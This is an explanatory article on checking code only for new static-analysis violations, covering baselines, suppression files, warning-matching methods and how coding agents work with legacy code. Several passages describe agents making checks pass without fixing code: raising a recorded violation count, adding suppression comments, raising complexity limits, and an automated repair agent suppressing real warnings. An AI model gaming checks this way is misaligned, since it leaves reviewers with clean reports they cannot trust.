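# Checking coding agents only for new violations: baselines, suppressions and legacy code

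## What does it mean to check a coding agent only for new violations?

In delta-only monitoring, a tool compares the rule violations it finds in software with a record of known violations and reports only the new ones. Teams use it mainly on old code, where a complete report can run to thousands of entries. It matters for AI because coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision, now submit changes to projects that check code this way. A clean result means that the change added nothing the tool classed as new. The code may still contain many known violations, which the report omits by design.

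### Rules, warnings and agents

A static analyser is a program that inspects code without running it and reports where the code breaks a rule. A lightweight one is called a linter, after Lint, which Stephen C. Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in 1978 to check C programs. Some rules catch likely bugs, others concern style, and many apply only to a single project. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a controlled study of how coding agents repair rule violations, gives examples of project rules such as limits on which layers of a system may depend on which others, a ban on console output in service code, and a requirement that a new command ship with its test. Projects often write such rules down only in their contributor guides, or not at all, but an analyser can check a rule only if somebody has put it in a form the analyser can apply.

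A violation is a place where code breaks a rule. A warning is a tool's report of a violation, and it can be false. Guo, Joshy and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Static Warning Cascading Tools (Experience Paper)*, say that analysers produce overwhelming numbers of warnings, many of them false. A record of "known violations" is therefore a record of known warnings. It includes some places where the code breaks no rule, and it omits every violation the analyser missed.

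Legacy code is code that a team still relies on and has to change, and it often predates the rules the team now applies. Coding agents work on it much as human developers do. They read a repository (the project's files and their history), edit files, run commands and commit the result, which saves the changes to that history. They then usually open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people and programs examine before it joins the main code. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, that agent can pick up a task from a project's issue list, create a pull request and revise it in response to comments. The practice was widespread by 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studies 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 GitHub repositories and compares five commercial agents with a matched human group.

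Before a merge, a server normally runs the project's tests and analysers on the pull request, a practice called continuous integration (CI). The *FAQ* for golangci-lint, a linter for the Go language, tells teams to fail the build if the linter's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, is anything but zero. Warnings that the tool filters out do not make the build fail.

An agent can also use the linter's output before anyone reviews its change. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the Copilot agent runs the project's tests and linter, along with several security checks, and tries to fix any problems before it requests review. A team can therefore use the same output to decide whether to accept a change, and the agent can use it to find what to repair. If that output lists only new violations, the agent gets no instruction about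 the old ones.

The agent still reads the old code, though. *ContextCov* (2026), which presents a method for turning agents' written instructions into automatic checks, observes that agents often break coding standards by imitating local patterns, even when those patterns conflict with the documented rules. An agent can therefore copy an old violation that the linter no longer reports into new code.

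### The check as a formula

Let *V* be the violations that the analyser finds after a change, and let *B* be the baseline, the record of violations already known. The tool tries to match each member of *V* to an entry in *B*, and reports what is left over:

*N* = { *v* ∈ *V* : *v* matches no entry in *B* }

The documentation of SARB, a program that adds baselines to other analysers, gives the same procedure in words: take the latest results, remove the issues in the baseline, and report the rest. Comparing the two lists also yields two groups besides the new violations. JetBrains, the maker of an analyser called Qodana, labels a problem "unchanged" if it was in the baseline and remains in the code, and "absent" if it was in the baseline and has since gone. Provided that each entry matches at most one violation, the sizes of the groups obey a simple equation:

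|*V*| = |*B*| − |absent| + |*N*|

If a project had 400 recorded violations and has since fixed ten and added none, a full scan, which reports every violation in the repository, lists the remaining 390, while the delta-only check passes because none of them are new.

This procedure depends heavily on how the tool matches current warnings to earlier ones. If a developer inserts a line at the top of a file, every warning below it moves down, and a tool that compared line numbers would report all of them again. OASIS, which publishes SARIF, a common format for analysers' results, describes the problem as grouping results that are "logically identical" although their positions differ. The tool will report old violations again if it matches too strictly, and can miss new ones if it matches too loosely.

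The scope of *V* also matters, because *N* cannot contain a violation that the analyser did not check for. In GitLab's design for diff-based scanning, the analyser examines only the modified files and a neighbourhood of files around them. If a change causes a violation outside that neighbourhood, the violation never enters *V*, so even a perfect baseline cannot help detect it.

The baseline *B* is often an ordinary file in the repository, so unless the project restricts edits to it, a coding agent can change the standard it has to meet. There is little direct evidence on how agents treat baseline files. The closest practitioner account is about numerical limits. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer describes letting agents raise such limits slightly where they judged a rewrite unnecessary or impossible. The only limit the agent frequently raised was the one on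 cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many paths run through a function. The developer later found that the guidance for this limit, unlike the others, did not call an increase an absolute exception. This is one person's experience with one application, but raising a limit resembles adding to a baseline because both make the report clean without changing the code.

### Four ways of deciding what is old

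The most literal form of *B* is a stored baseline file. *The Baseline*, about the PHP code analyser PHPStan, shows one in which each entry holds an error message, a file path and a count. One sample entry permits two errors about an unused variable in CommandHelper.php. On later runs, PHPStan skips the errors listed in the baseline and reports the others. The JavaScript linter ESLint keeps a similar record, which its documentation calls a suppressions file.

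A suppression in the narrower sense is written in the code itself. The comment `// eslint-disable-next-line no-console` turns off one rule for the next line, and the author can add a reason. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of suppressions that human developers wrote for the analysers FindBugs and SpotBugs, found that annotations in the code tend to have a more limited scope than separate filter files. According to PHPStan's documentation, an inline comment ties the exemption to a location, whereas PHPStan's baseline can record only how many errors a file contains. Suppressions aren't limited to old code. A developer or an agent can add one above a line written a minute ago, and the linter will treat it the same way as one above a ten-year-old line.

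Other tools filter warnings by changed lines instead of using a list of exemptions. With the option `--new-from-merge-base=main`, golangci-lint compares its warnings with the output of `git diff`, which lists the differences between two versions of the code, and reports only those on changed lines. It therefore misses any warning that a change causes on an untouched line. Adding the option `--whole-files` includes all warnings in the changed files, even those unrelated to the change.

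The remaining method is to compare the results with those for an earlier commit. Semgrep, a security-focused analyser, can scan the code before and after a chosen commit and report only the new findings. Here the tool computes *B* afresh each time, which requires a second analysis. According to an article on Habr about how these methods work, running the PHP linter NoVerify in this way takes almost twice as long. Researchers use the same technique to measure agents' work. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran the analyser SonarQube on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged pull requests that agents had written for Python projects. Its results therefore describe only the problems that the agents' changes added, not those already in the repository.

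These methods differ in how they treat a violation that is merged anyway, for example because a reviewer overrides a failed check. A stored baseline doesn't include the violation, so the tool keeps reporting it until somebody fixes or accepts it. A changed-line filter and a comparison with the latest commit on the main branch both stop reporting it once the next pull request starts from the merged code, because the violation then counts as old without anyone editing a record. Semgrep recommends comparison scans for pull requests and full scans for the main branch, where a full scan can still show violations that earlier comparisons let through.

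### An invented example

Suppose that a shop's software contains a JavaScript file, `src/orders.js`, with functions named `createOrder`, `shipOrder` and `cancelOrder`. Each one prints a message with `console.log`. Years later the team adopts a proper logging component and turns on ESLint's `no-console` rule as an error. The file now has three violations. The team records them instead of fixing them, using the format that ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) sets out:

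```json
{
  "src/orders.js": {
    "no-console": { "count": 3 }
  }
}
```

The team then asks a coding agent to add refunds. The agent reads the file, follows the style of the existing functions and writes this:

```js
function refundOrder(order) {
  order.status = "refunded";
  console.log("Refunded", order.id);
}
```

The table shows how many `no-console` violations three kinds of check would report for the original file and for several possible outcomes. The counts in the middle column are for a tool that matches violations one for one.

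| State of the file | Full scan | Delta-only check, ideal matching | ESLint with its count file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's change | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `refundOrder` added, using the new logger | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `refundOrder` added, using `console.log` | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The same code, after someone raises the count to 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows four errors because ESLint stores only a count for each rule and file, so it can't reliably tell which of the four calls is new. Once the count exceeds the permitted number, ESLint reports every violation of that rule in the file. Its developers chose this to avoid guessing which violations to hide. An agent that adds one violation therefore also sees three older ones, which it may or may not treat as part of its task.

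Several edits would make the report clean again. The agent could replace its `console.log` with the new logger, which is what the rule is for. It could also put a suppression comment above the call, or raise the recorded count from 3 to 4. All three would pass the check in CI. The comment would also hide the call from an ordinary ESLint run without the baseline, so a strictly full scan has to ignore suppression comments as well as the baseline.

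### Grandfathered and ratcheted violations

The three original calls in `orders.js` are grandfathered violations, which the check does not report because they were present when the team made the baseline. SciTools' *Baseline existing violations (focus on new code)*, the documentation for another analyser, explains that the tool stops flagging baselined violations as new but still lets developers view them. Developers do have to look for these violations themselves.

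If someone raises the count to 4, the call in `refundOrder` becomes a ratcheted violation, which is one that arose after the first baseline and that a later update accepted by raising the permitted total. The new file doesn't distinguish this call from the other three, because the entry only changes from 3 to 4. To find out which calls the team inherited and which it accepted later, a reviewer would have to check the history of both the code and the baseline. PHPStan's documentation describes regenerating the whole baseline as a tempting way to deal with new errors, and lists the missing location and the missing explanation among the drawbacks.

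Engineers mostly use the word "ratchet" for the opposite practice. A mechanical ratchet lets a part move in only one direction, and in a tightening ratchet the permitted number of violations may fall but never rise. A script of this type in Flutter's code repository compares the counts of certain patterns in the code with fixed expected figures, such as 28 for uses of `any`, a TypeScript type that switches off most type checking. According to the script's comments, if the number can only go down, the pattern will eventually disappear.

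A check for new violations can still allow exceptions. *How we evolve code*, by Sardesai and Teton-Landis, describes a "ratcheting" system at the software company Notion that automatically lowers the allowed number of errors when a developer fixes one and blocks the merge when a developer adds one. A developer can still raise the limit with approval, so a file under this system can gain new violations that someone has approved. If Notion's rules applied to `orders.js`, fixing the call in `shipOrder` would lower the limit to 2, and the agent's new `console.log` would then need approval even though it would only return the file to its original count of three.

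Baselines and suppressions are instructions to a tool, but developers also leave notes about known problems for one another, such as TODO or FIXME comments. Researchers call a shortcut that a developer acknowledges in this way self-admitted technical debt, or SATD (Li, Soliman and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry*).

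## Why do teams leave old violations alone?

Teams usually leave old violations alone because there are so many. Turning on a strict rule in an old repository flags every existing violation at once, often far more than anyone has time to fix. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) reports that running SonarQube with its default 479 rules on 132 open-source Java projects produced 95,083 warnings, or about 720 per project.

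PHPStan's documentation describes teams that put off upgrading the analyser because the new version found hundreds of new errors in their code. With a baseline, such a team can upgrade immediately and apply the newer rules to new code. This is probably the best argument for checking only for new violations. A team without a baseline could in theory fix everything first, but ESLint's developers say that teams instead downgrade the rule so that it no longer counts as an error, switch it off in particular files, or scatter suppression comments through the code. Downgrading the rule or switching it off lets in new violations along with the old ones.

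Important violations are also easy to miss in a long list. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, who could easily overlook a serious signal among the noisy ones. Google had similar trouble with an early system called BugBot. According to Reid's *Lessons from building static analysis tools at Google*, a set of notes on a paper about the company's tools, developers ignored BugBot's dashboard of bugs. When Google filed the bugs as individual reports instead, 84% of them went unfixed. Slides from Google list some reasons developers don't fix reported bugs: the report goes to the wrong person, the results are stale, or the bug has little impact because it is in old code.

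### The Infer comparison at Facebook

The clearest published figures come from Facebook's use of Infer, an analyser that looks for problems such as memory errors in Java, Objective-C and C++ code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, an article by engineers who developed the company's analysers, reports that Infer at first ran once a night on the whole Android codebase. The team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The developers acted on almost none, although the team thought fewer than 20% of Infer's warnings were false.

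The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and had it post warnings as comments during code review. By default, it posted only warnings that the change had introduced. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis was the same. Peter O'Hearn's slides for *Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* date this lesson to 2014, and Facebook's announcement of Infer's open-source release reported a fix rate of around 80% in the preceding months.

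Facebook's developers gave two explanations. Developers have to put their current work aside to think about an unrelated warning, whereas during code review the relevant code is already on their mind. Warnings about a change also reach the person who made it, while the person who wrote the code behind an old warning may have left the company.

The comparison has serious limits as evidence for delta-only monitoring. It was not a controlled experiment, and the first group contained at most 30 issues, which the team had picked by hand. The switch also changed several things at once: the warnings concerned newer code, went to its author, and arrived while the author was still working on it. Facebook didn't test what developers would do with an old warning in a function they were already editing. They might well have fixed many, since the interruption would have been small. The figures are good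 evidence against sending people lists of old warnings out of context, but weaker evidence for hiding old warnings during review.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to coding agents. An agent doesn't get tired of a backlog, and a team can start a separate session for each old warning. Somebody still has to review the changes, though, so much of the work may move from repair to review.

Facebook's security work shows that old warnings can get attention if reading them is somebody's job. Another of its analysers, Zoncolan, traces how untrusted data moves through more than 100 million lines of server code. Facebook ran it on each change and also regularly on the full codebase. Security engineers sorted the results of the full scans before filing tasks for the product teams. Over six months, the full scans detected 122 severe issues, and Zoncolan caught 211 at code review. Some of the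 122 may have been recent, because only about a third of Zoncolan's categories ran at review and the full scans also picked up less certain alarms about merged changes.

Google went further with checks that it built into its compiler. According to Reid, a dedicated team had to submit fixes across the entire codebase before Google could turn such a check on. This leaves no grandfathered violations, but few organisations could spare a team for it.

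### Does code become safer with age?

Volume makes it hard to fix old violations, and there is some evidence that fixing them is also less urgent. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker can exploit, become rarer as code ages. It concerns memory-safety vulnerabilities, which arise when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. If the average vulnerability survives for λ years and the lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the share still present after *t* years is

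*e*<sup>−*t*/λ</sup>

Google calculates that five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 3.4 to 7.4 times lower than new code. The smaller figure is based on vulnerability lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, and the larger one on lifetimes observed in Android and Chromium. These figures imply average lifetimes of about 4.1 and 2.5 years, so half the vulnerabilities would be gone after about 2.8 or 1.7 years. The results come from a model, but Google also reported in 2021 that the density of Android's memory-safety bugs fell with the age of the code.

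Google concluded that rewriting old code brings diminishing returns. The Android team left most of its older code alone and increasingly wrote new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Memory-safety problems fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). Google says its parallel efforts to make the older code safer may have contributed. Still, the result supports the main idea behind delta-only checks, which is that a team with limited time should first stop adding problems.

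The same reasoning may not apply to other rules. Vulnerabilities become rarer because people find them, through crashes, testing or attacks, and then fix them. Nobody would find the three old `console.log` calls in the invented `orders.js` file this way, because they don't crash anything. They will still be there in ten years unless somebody edits the file for another reason. The same is true of a forbidden dependency between two layers of a system, which may become harder to remove as more code relies on it.

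Ayewah and Pugh (2010), in *The Google FindBugs fixit*, studied a May 2009 event at which hundreds of Google engineers reviewed thousands of warnings from FindBugs, a Java analyser. The engineers flagged most of the issues for fixing, but few appeared to be causing serious problems in production. Many violations that engineers thought worth fixing had therefore stayed in the code, and leaving them there seems to have done little immediate harm.

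The argument from age also barely applies to old code that somebody is editing again, since the study that Google cites found most vulnerabilities in new *or recently modified* code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Its decoder keeps a table of which slice, or section, of a video frame each block belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one of them has that number. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a real block and writes outside the memory it should use. The mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers restructured the code. Coding agents that work on legacy code also restructure it, so a team can't assume that a weakness that has been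 harmless so far will stay harmless.

### The cost and risk of repair

Every repair is also a change to working code, and it may break something. As a rough rule, an old violation is worth repairing if

*p* × *L* > *c* + *r* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the violation will cause harm while the code is in use, and *L* is the severity of that harm. On the other side, *c* is the effort of making and reviewing the repair, *r* is the chance that the repair breaks something, and *D* is the resulting damage. For most old violations *p* is small, so a large *c* is enough to justify leaving them alone. The formula omits at least one risk of waiting, that agents may copy the old pattern into new code.

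AI has greatly reduced one part of *c*. CodeCureAgent, built by Joos and colleagues, uses one agent to decide whether a warning is valid and another to repair the code or, if the warning is false, suppress it. The system accepts a patch only if the project still builds, the tests pass, and the analyser no longer reports the warning and reports no new ones. Joos and colleagues tried it on 1,000 of their SonarQube warnings, from 106 of the Java projects. For 96.8% of the warnings, it produced a patch that passed all these checks, which they call a plausible fix. Each warning took about four minutes and cost an average of 2.9 cents in model fees. At that price, all 95,083 warnings would cost about $2,800. The system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so current agents can probably do better.

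A plausible fix isn't necessarily a repair, however. Of the 968, 303 were suppressions, which left the code as it was. One of the researchers also inspected 291 results by hand, one for each rule that the projects had broken, and judged 251 of them (86.3%) correct. Their figures break down as follows:

| Outcome for the 291 inspected warnings | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid warning, correct repair | 170 |
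| False warning, correct suppression | 81 |
| Valid warning that the agent classed as false | 19 |
| False warning that the agent classed as valid | 5 |
| Correctly classed, but no patch passed the checks | 8 |
| Correctly classed, but the patch that passed was wrong | 8 |

The 19 valid warnings in the third row matter most for a team thinking of clearing its baseline this way. The agent suppressed 100 of the inspected warnings and was wrong about these 19. A baseline keeps a list of old warnings to come back to, but a mistaken suppression marks a real problem as a false alarm and may stay in the code for years.

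Treating a false warning as valid can be worse, because the agent may then break correct code. In one of the projects, SonarQube reported a private field as unused, and its documentation advised removing such fields. But the Lombok library was generating code that depended on the field, so removing it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube recognises this case.

Without any of the automatic checks, the system would have accepted 249 patches that the full set rejects. Dropping only the tests would have let through just nine, which could mean either that the patches rarely broke anything or that the tests rarely detected it. Joos and colleagues had also left out projects that didn't build or had failing tests, so the study doesn't show how an agent would do on code with no working tests, which is the code many teams are most afraid to touch. Larger repairs were less reliable,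 with 99.4% of single-line patches passing the checks compared with 75% of the 36 that changed several files. A repair to the structure of a system, such as moving a dependency between layers, would often be one of these larger repairs.

Reported failure rates for AI-written security patches vary widely. Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study whose main result is in the interview's title, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. By contrast, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well AI systems find and fix vulnerabilities, cites an OpenAI pipeline in which only 0.53% of fixes were later rolled back. The two figures measure different things, since a team rolls back a fix only if it notices a problem. The survey also cites an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 human-written security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

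### AI systems that find old flaws

In 2026, AI systems put the argument from age to a new test by finding serious flaws in code that experts had examined for years, including the one in FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues describe another flaw, which had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found it in about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

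Lbath and colleagues found a broader rise in public records of severe vulnerabilities that had been in the code for at least ten years. From July to October 2026, people reported these vulnerabilities 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of the increase reflected a general surge in vulnerability reports, and the share of old vulnerabilities among those with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2 to 3% of records.

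These findings weaken the argument from age, but I​ think only in part.

We can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only if somebody has found it, so old code may have looked safe partly because searching it thoroughly took so much work. New code could still have more vulnerabilities per line, as Google's model predicts. But a low density of vulnerabilities in old code is less reassuring when a codebase contains millions of old lines and anybody can search them with little effort.

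Attackers can use the same methods. Lbath and colleagues found that openly downloadable models took about 10 to 14 months to match the first systems that found vulnerabilities without human help. They see no sign so far that attacks follow disclosure any faster. Among vulnerabilities with a listed attack within 90 days, the median delay has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. An attacker using an old flaw that nobody else had noticed would not show up in that measure.

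Most of this bears only indirectly on baselines. Human reviewers and automated testing had missed the FFmpeg flaw, so no team had knowingly put off fixing it. Cheap AI search is mainly a reason to re-examine old code with better tools. But it also raises *p* for grandfathered security warnings, because an attacker could run the same analyser on open-source code and use an AI system to find which warnings lead to a usable attack.

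Finding more flaws also brings back the problem of volume. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that by May 2026 the company had reported an estimated 530 severe vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed 5 to 26% of reports that outsiders sent in bulk, compared with 58 to 94% in programmes that sent selected reports. The programmes also differed in how severe and valid their reports were, so selection may not explain the whole gap. In a pilot described by Wolf and Cochran in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

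A team can make a similar selection before it creates a baseline. Only about 1.6% of the 95,083 SonarQube warnings were in the two security categories, or roughly 12 of the 720 warnings in an average project. Someone could read those 12 in an afternoon and record the rest in the baseline.

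## How does a tool decide that a violation is new?

A delta-only tool compares warnings by certain features, such as the file, the rule or the surrounding text, and treats two warnings as the same violation if those features match. The choice of features determines which edits cause the tool to report an old violation as new, and which new violations it mistakes for old ones.

### Counting violations

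ESLint's count file groups violations only by file path and rule. Suppose the agent working on `orders.js` adds `refundOrder` with its `console.log`, and also replaces the old call in `shipOrder` with the new logger. The file still has three violations, so ESLint reports nothing, although one of them is new. If the agent added another `console.log` call, say in an `exchangeOrder` function, the file would exceed its count and ESLint would report all four.

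Suppose the baseline permits *c* violations of a rule in a file, and a change removes *f* of them and adds *a* others. The file now has *n* = *c* − *f* + *a* violations. ESLint reports none of them if *a* ≤ *f*, and all *n* if *a* > *f*. Each violation removed therefore allows one new violation to go unreported, whether the agent repaired the old code or deleted it. According to ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions*, the linter exits with an error if the file contains fewer violations than the baseline permits, but this does not catch a change with *a* = *f*, because the count is still *c*.

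Violation counts don't change when code moves within a file, so an agent can reorder every function in `orders.js` without triggering a report. But each count is tied to a file path, so if the agent renames the file or moves `shipOrder` to a different one, the tool treats the old violations as new.

PHPStan also compares error messages, and the message for the two errors in CommandHelper.php includes the name of the unused variable, `$container`. If an agent removes one of these errors and introduces an unused `$logger` in the same file, PHPStan reports the new error, which a count per rule would have missed. But renaming `$container` makes both old errors look new. Comparing messages also doesn't help when the old and new violations produce the same message. ESLint's message for `no-console` doesn't include what the call prints, so adding it to the record would not reveal the swap in `orders.js`.

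### The dispute over counts

ESLint's developers knew about the swap before they released the feature. A contributor called softius proposed the feature in April 2024, under the title *feat: Introduce baseline system to suppress existing errors*. One reviewer, bradzacher, objected that a developer could add as many violations as they removed without changing the count. In the reviewer's example, a function calls `console.log` when a condition is true, and an edit makes it do so when the condition is false instead. The edit changes what the code does, but the count is still one. bradzacher preferred to record the line and column of each violation, which would raise more false alarms but miss fewer new violations.

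PHPStan's creator, Ondřej Mirtes, disagreed. PHPStan had offered a baseline for almost five years by then, and Mirtes called it the analyser's most popular feature. In his experience, an entry with a line number goes out of date very quickly. An error that disappears from one place in a file and appears in another has most likely been moved. A team with a baseline has also chosen to ignore some errors.

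Later in the thread for softius's *feat: Introduce a way to suppress violations* (2024), which ESLint eventually accepted, a user called Humni describes a tool that matched violations by exact line on more than 30 production projects. Most pull requests caused no trouble, but an edit near the top of a file could make the tool report all the existing errors below it. Developers then changed the baseline too often because they didn't want to fix errors unrelated to their work. Humni recommended counting violations instead of matching lines. False alarms can lead to hidden violations, because a developer who regenerates the baseline to clear ten old errors may also record a new one.

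Mirtes suggested a way to keep line numbers by storing the commit at which the tool made each entry. The tool could then use `git diff` to calculate where the line should be now. If somebody had inserted a line above a violation on line 12, the tool would look for the violation on line 13. He warned that this could become slow as the code moved further from the original commit.

softius accepted that both were right about the facts, but did not regard the swap as a problem. On this view a baseline is an agreement that a file may contain a certain number of errors of one kind, and a team that wants more can add a check in Git or CI. ESLint's maintainers settled on counts as good enough for a first version.

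ESLint's draft algorithm hid errors one by one until it reached the permitted count. If the agent had put `refundOrder` at the top of `orders.js` and left all three old calls in place, this would probably have hidden the new call and reported the old one in `cancelOrder`. A maintainer asked for ESLint to report either all the errors for a rule in a file or none of them, which is how it now works.

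### Matching the code around a violation

Other tools locate a violation without using a line number. Rush Stack, a set of tools for large JavaScript and TypeScript repositories, has its own ESLint suppression file, which identifies violations by scope, a named region of code such as a method within a class. One of its developers told the ESLint thread that the team chose scopes after building prototypes with counts, line numbers and full messages. Microsoft and TikTok were using the scope-based system in two very large repositories.

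An entry that identifies a violation by its scope still matches after most edits, including a complete rewrite of the function's contents, but not after the function is renamed. Until it is pruned, the entry also covers any new violation of the same rule in that function. Rush Stack advises teams that use *@rushstack/eslint-bulk* to prune regularly so that ESLint catches new violations in scopes that somebody has cleaned up.

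PVS-Studio, an analyser for C, C++, C# and Java, looks at the text instead. According to PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), it hides a warning if six features match an entry in its record:

- a hash of the flagged line
- a hash of the line before it
- a hash of the line after it
- the file name
- the code of the rule
- the message

A hash is a short value that the tool calculates from the text, and it changes if the text does. PVS-Studio leaves out spaces, tabs and its own suppression comments when it calculates the hashes, and it replaces each number in the message with an underscore. It can still match an old violation if the three lines move together, any distance up or down the file, but changing the content of any one of them makes the violation look new.

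The method can also miss new violations in copied code. If an agent duplicates three lines exactly within the same file, the warning on the copy has the same six features as the original warning, so the existing entry hides it. This is an inference from the published rules, but the case may arise in practice because agents tend to imitate the code around them.

The table applies the three methods to `orders.js`, assuming that the old functions have the same layout as `refundOrder`. Each row starts from the original file with its three recorded violations. PVS-Studio doesn't check JavaScript, so its column shows the results for a tool that matches violations in the same way.

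| The agent's edit | Violations that are really new | Reported with ESLint's counts | Reported with Rush Stack's scopes | Reported with PVS-Studio's three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the call in `shipOrder` and adds one in `refundOrder` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the whole of `shipOrder` under a new name | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds a second call in `shipOrder`, just above the old one | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
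| Renames `shipOrder` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrites the line above each old call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Renames the file | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each method misses a different kind of new violation, so a team can't choose one on strictness alone. PVS-Studio's rule is the most sensitive of the three to small edits, but it is the only one that misses the copied function.

### Comparing two versions of the code

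A tool with access to both versions of the code can also use the differences between them. In 2015 Avgustinov and colleagues published a method that tries several tests in order. Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, treat it as the state of the art and describe it as follows:

1. *Exact match.* The two warnings have the same rule, class, method, variable and line numbers.
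2. *Location.* The names agree, and the warnings lie at nearly the same distance from the start of the corresponding block in the diff. The method allows a difference of up to three lines.
3. *Snippet.* The names agree and the flagged code is identical, even if it has moved a long way.
4. *Hash.* For files that somebody has moved or renamed, the method splits the code at the warning into tokens (words and symbols) and compares one hash of the first few tokens and another of the rest. It accepts the pair if either hash agrees.

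Renaming a method makes the first three tests fail to match an old violation inside it. A few more edits nearby can make the fourth fail too, and the violation then looks new. The location test can also make a new violation look old, because it ignores the text of the line. This can happen when an agent removes one violation and adds another of the same rule two lines away in the same method.

The method also accepts the first match it finds, so one wrong match can cause others. In one of Li and Yang's examples, a test file contains three similar statements with the same warning, on lines 201, 203 and 205. A commit adds four lines above them, so they move to lines 205, 207 and 209. The exact test pairs the old warning on line 205 with the new warning on line 205, which belongs to a different statement. The old warnings on lines 201 and 203 are left unmatched and look fixed, and the warnings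 on lines 207 and 209 look new, although the commit didn't change any of the three statements.

Li and Yang measured how often such mistakes happen. They ran two analysers, PMD and SpotBugs, on about 18 months of history from each of four Java projects (JClouds, Kafka, Spring Boot and Guava) and took 3,451 warnings that the older method had classed as removed or new. Two researchers then worked out by hand what had really happened to each one. Of 1,445 supposedly new warnings, only 999 (69.1%) were new. The share varied enormously, from 31.9% for PMD on Guava to 96.3% for SpotBugs on Spring Boot. Across the removed and new warnings together, 1,174 had really been there all along. Li and Yang traced the errors to these causes:

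| Why the method lost track of an old warning | Number |
|---|---|
| Renamed class, method or variable | 437 |
| Similar statements that shifted to other lines | 366 |
| Large changes to the code | 285 |
| Names that the compiler generates, which can change by themselves | 86 |

Their own tool, StaticTracker, deals with the first two causes in particular. It runs a program that detects renames and updates the old warning's details to match. Then, instead of accepting the first match, it gives every possible pair of old and new warnings a score *s*: one point if the location test accepts the pair and another if the snippet test does. It then chooses the set of pairs *M* with the highest total score,

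Σ *s*(*w*, *w*′) over all pairs (*w*, *w*′) in *M*,

using each warning at most once. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds this set. In the test file above, the snippet test favours the correct partners, so the shift by four lines no longer sets off a chain of errors.

Of the warnings that StaticTracker classed as new, 92.9% were new. Overall precision, which also covers telling repaired warnings from deleted ones, rose from 64.4% to 90.3%. Both main changes were needed, since either one alone, combined with a fix for the compiler-generated names, reached only about 76%. An earlier version of the work, *A Better Approach to Track the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (Li, 2021), reported a rise from 66.9% to 90.0% on 3,452 warnings from the same projects. Li and Yang also ran StaticTracker on 2,014 further commits, where 794 of the 837 warnings it classed as new (94.9%)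 were new.

These figures show how often an old violation looks new. They show much less about how often a new violation looks old, because the sample contained only warnings that the older method had *not* matched. Li and Yang did check 384 of the more than six million warnings that StaticTracker had classed as old and found no mistakes, but a sample of this size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.8%, or nearly 50,000 warnings in six million. Their detailed results also imply that StaticTracker must have matched at least five new warnings to old ones. For SpotBugs on Kafka, the older method correctly identified 123 new warnings and StaticTracker 119, and for PMD on Spring Boot the number fell from 112 to 111. Five in 999 is very few, but a delta-only check hides these errors.

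*Static Code Analyzer Recommendation via Preference Mining* (2024) still uses the older location, snippet and hash matching to compare releases of Java projects.

### Syntax trees and control flow

Some tools compare the structure of the code instead of its lines. Guo and colleagues tested two of them in 2023 against SCALe, which uses an ordinary text comparison.

GumTree turns each version of the code into a syntax tree, which represents it as nested parts such as functions, statements and names, and then pairs up similar parts of the two trees. The researchers treated two warnings as the same if they were on paired parts and concerned the same type of weakness. A new function name or layout usually doesn't affect the matching. When a developer replaced `fprintf` with `checked_fprintf`, for example, GumTree was the only one of the three tools that recognised the old warning. Some C macros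 prevent GumTree from parsing the code properly, so old violations there can look new. It can also pair code in one function with similar code in an unrelated function, which makes a new violation in the second function look old.

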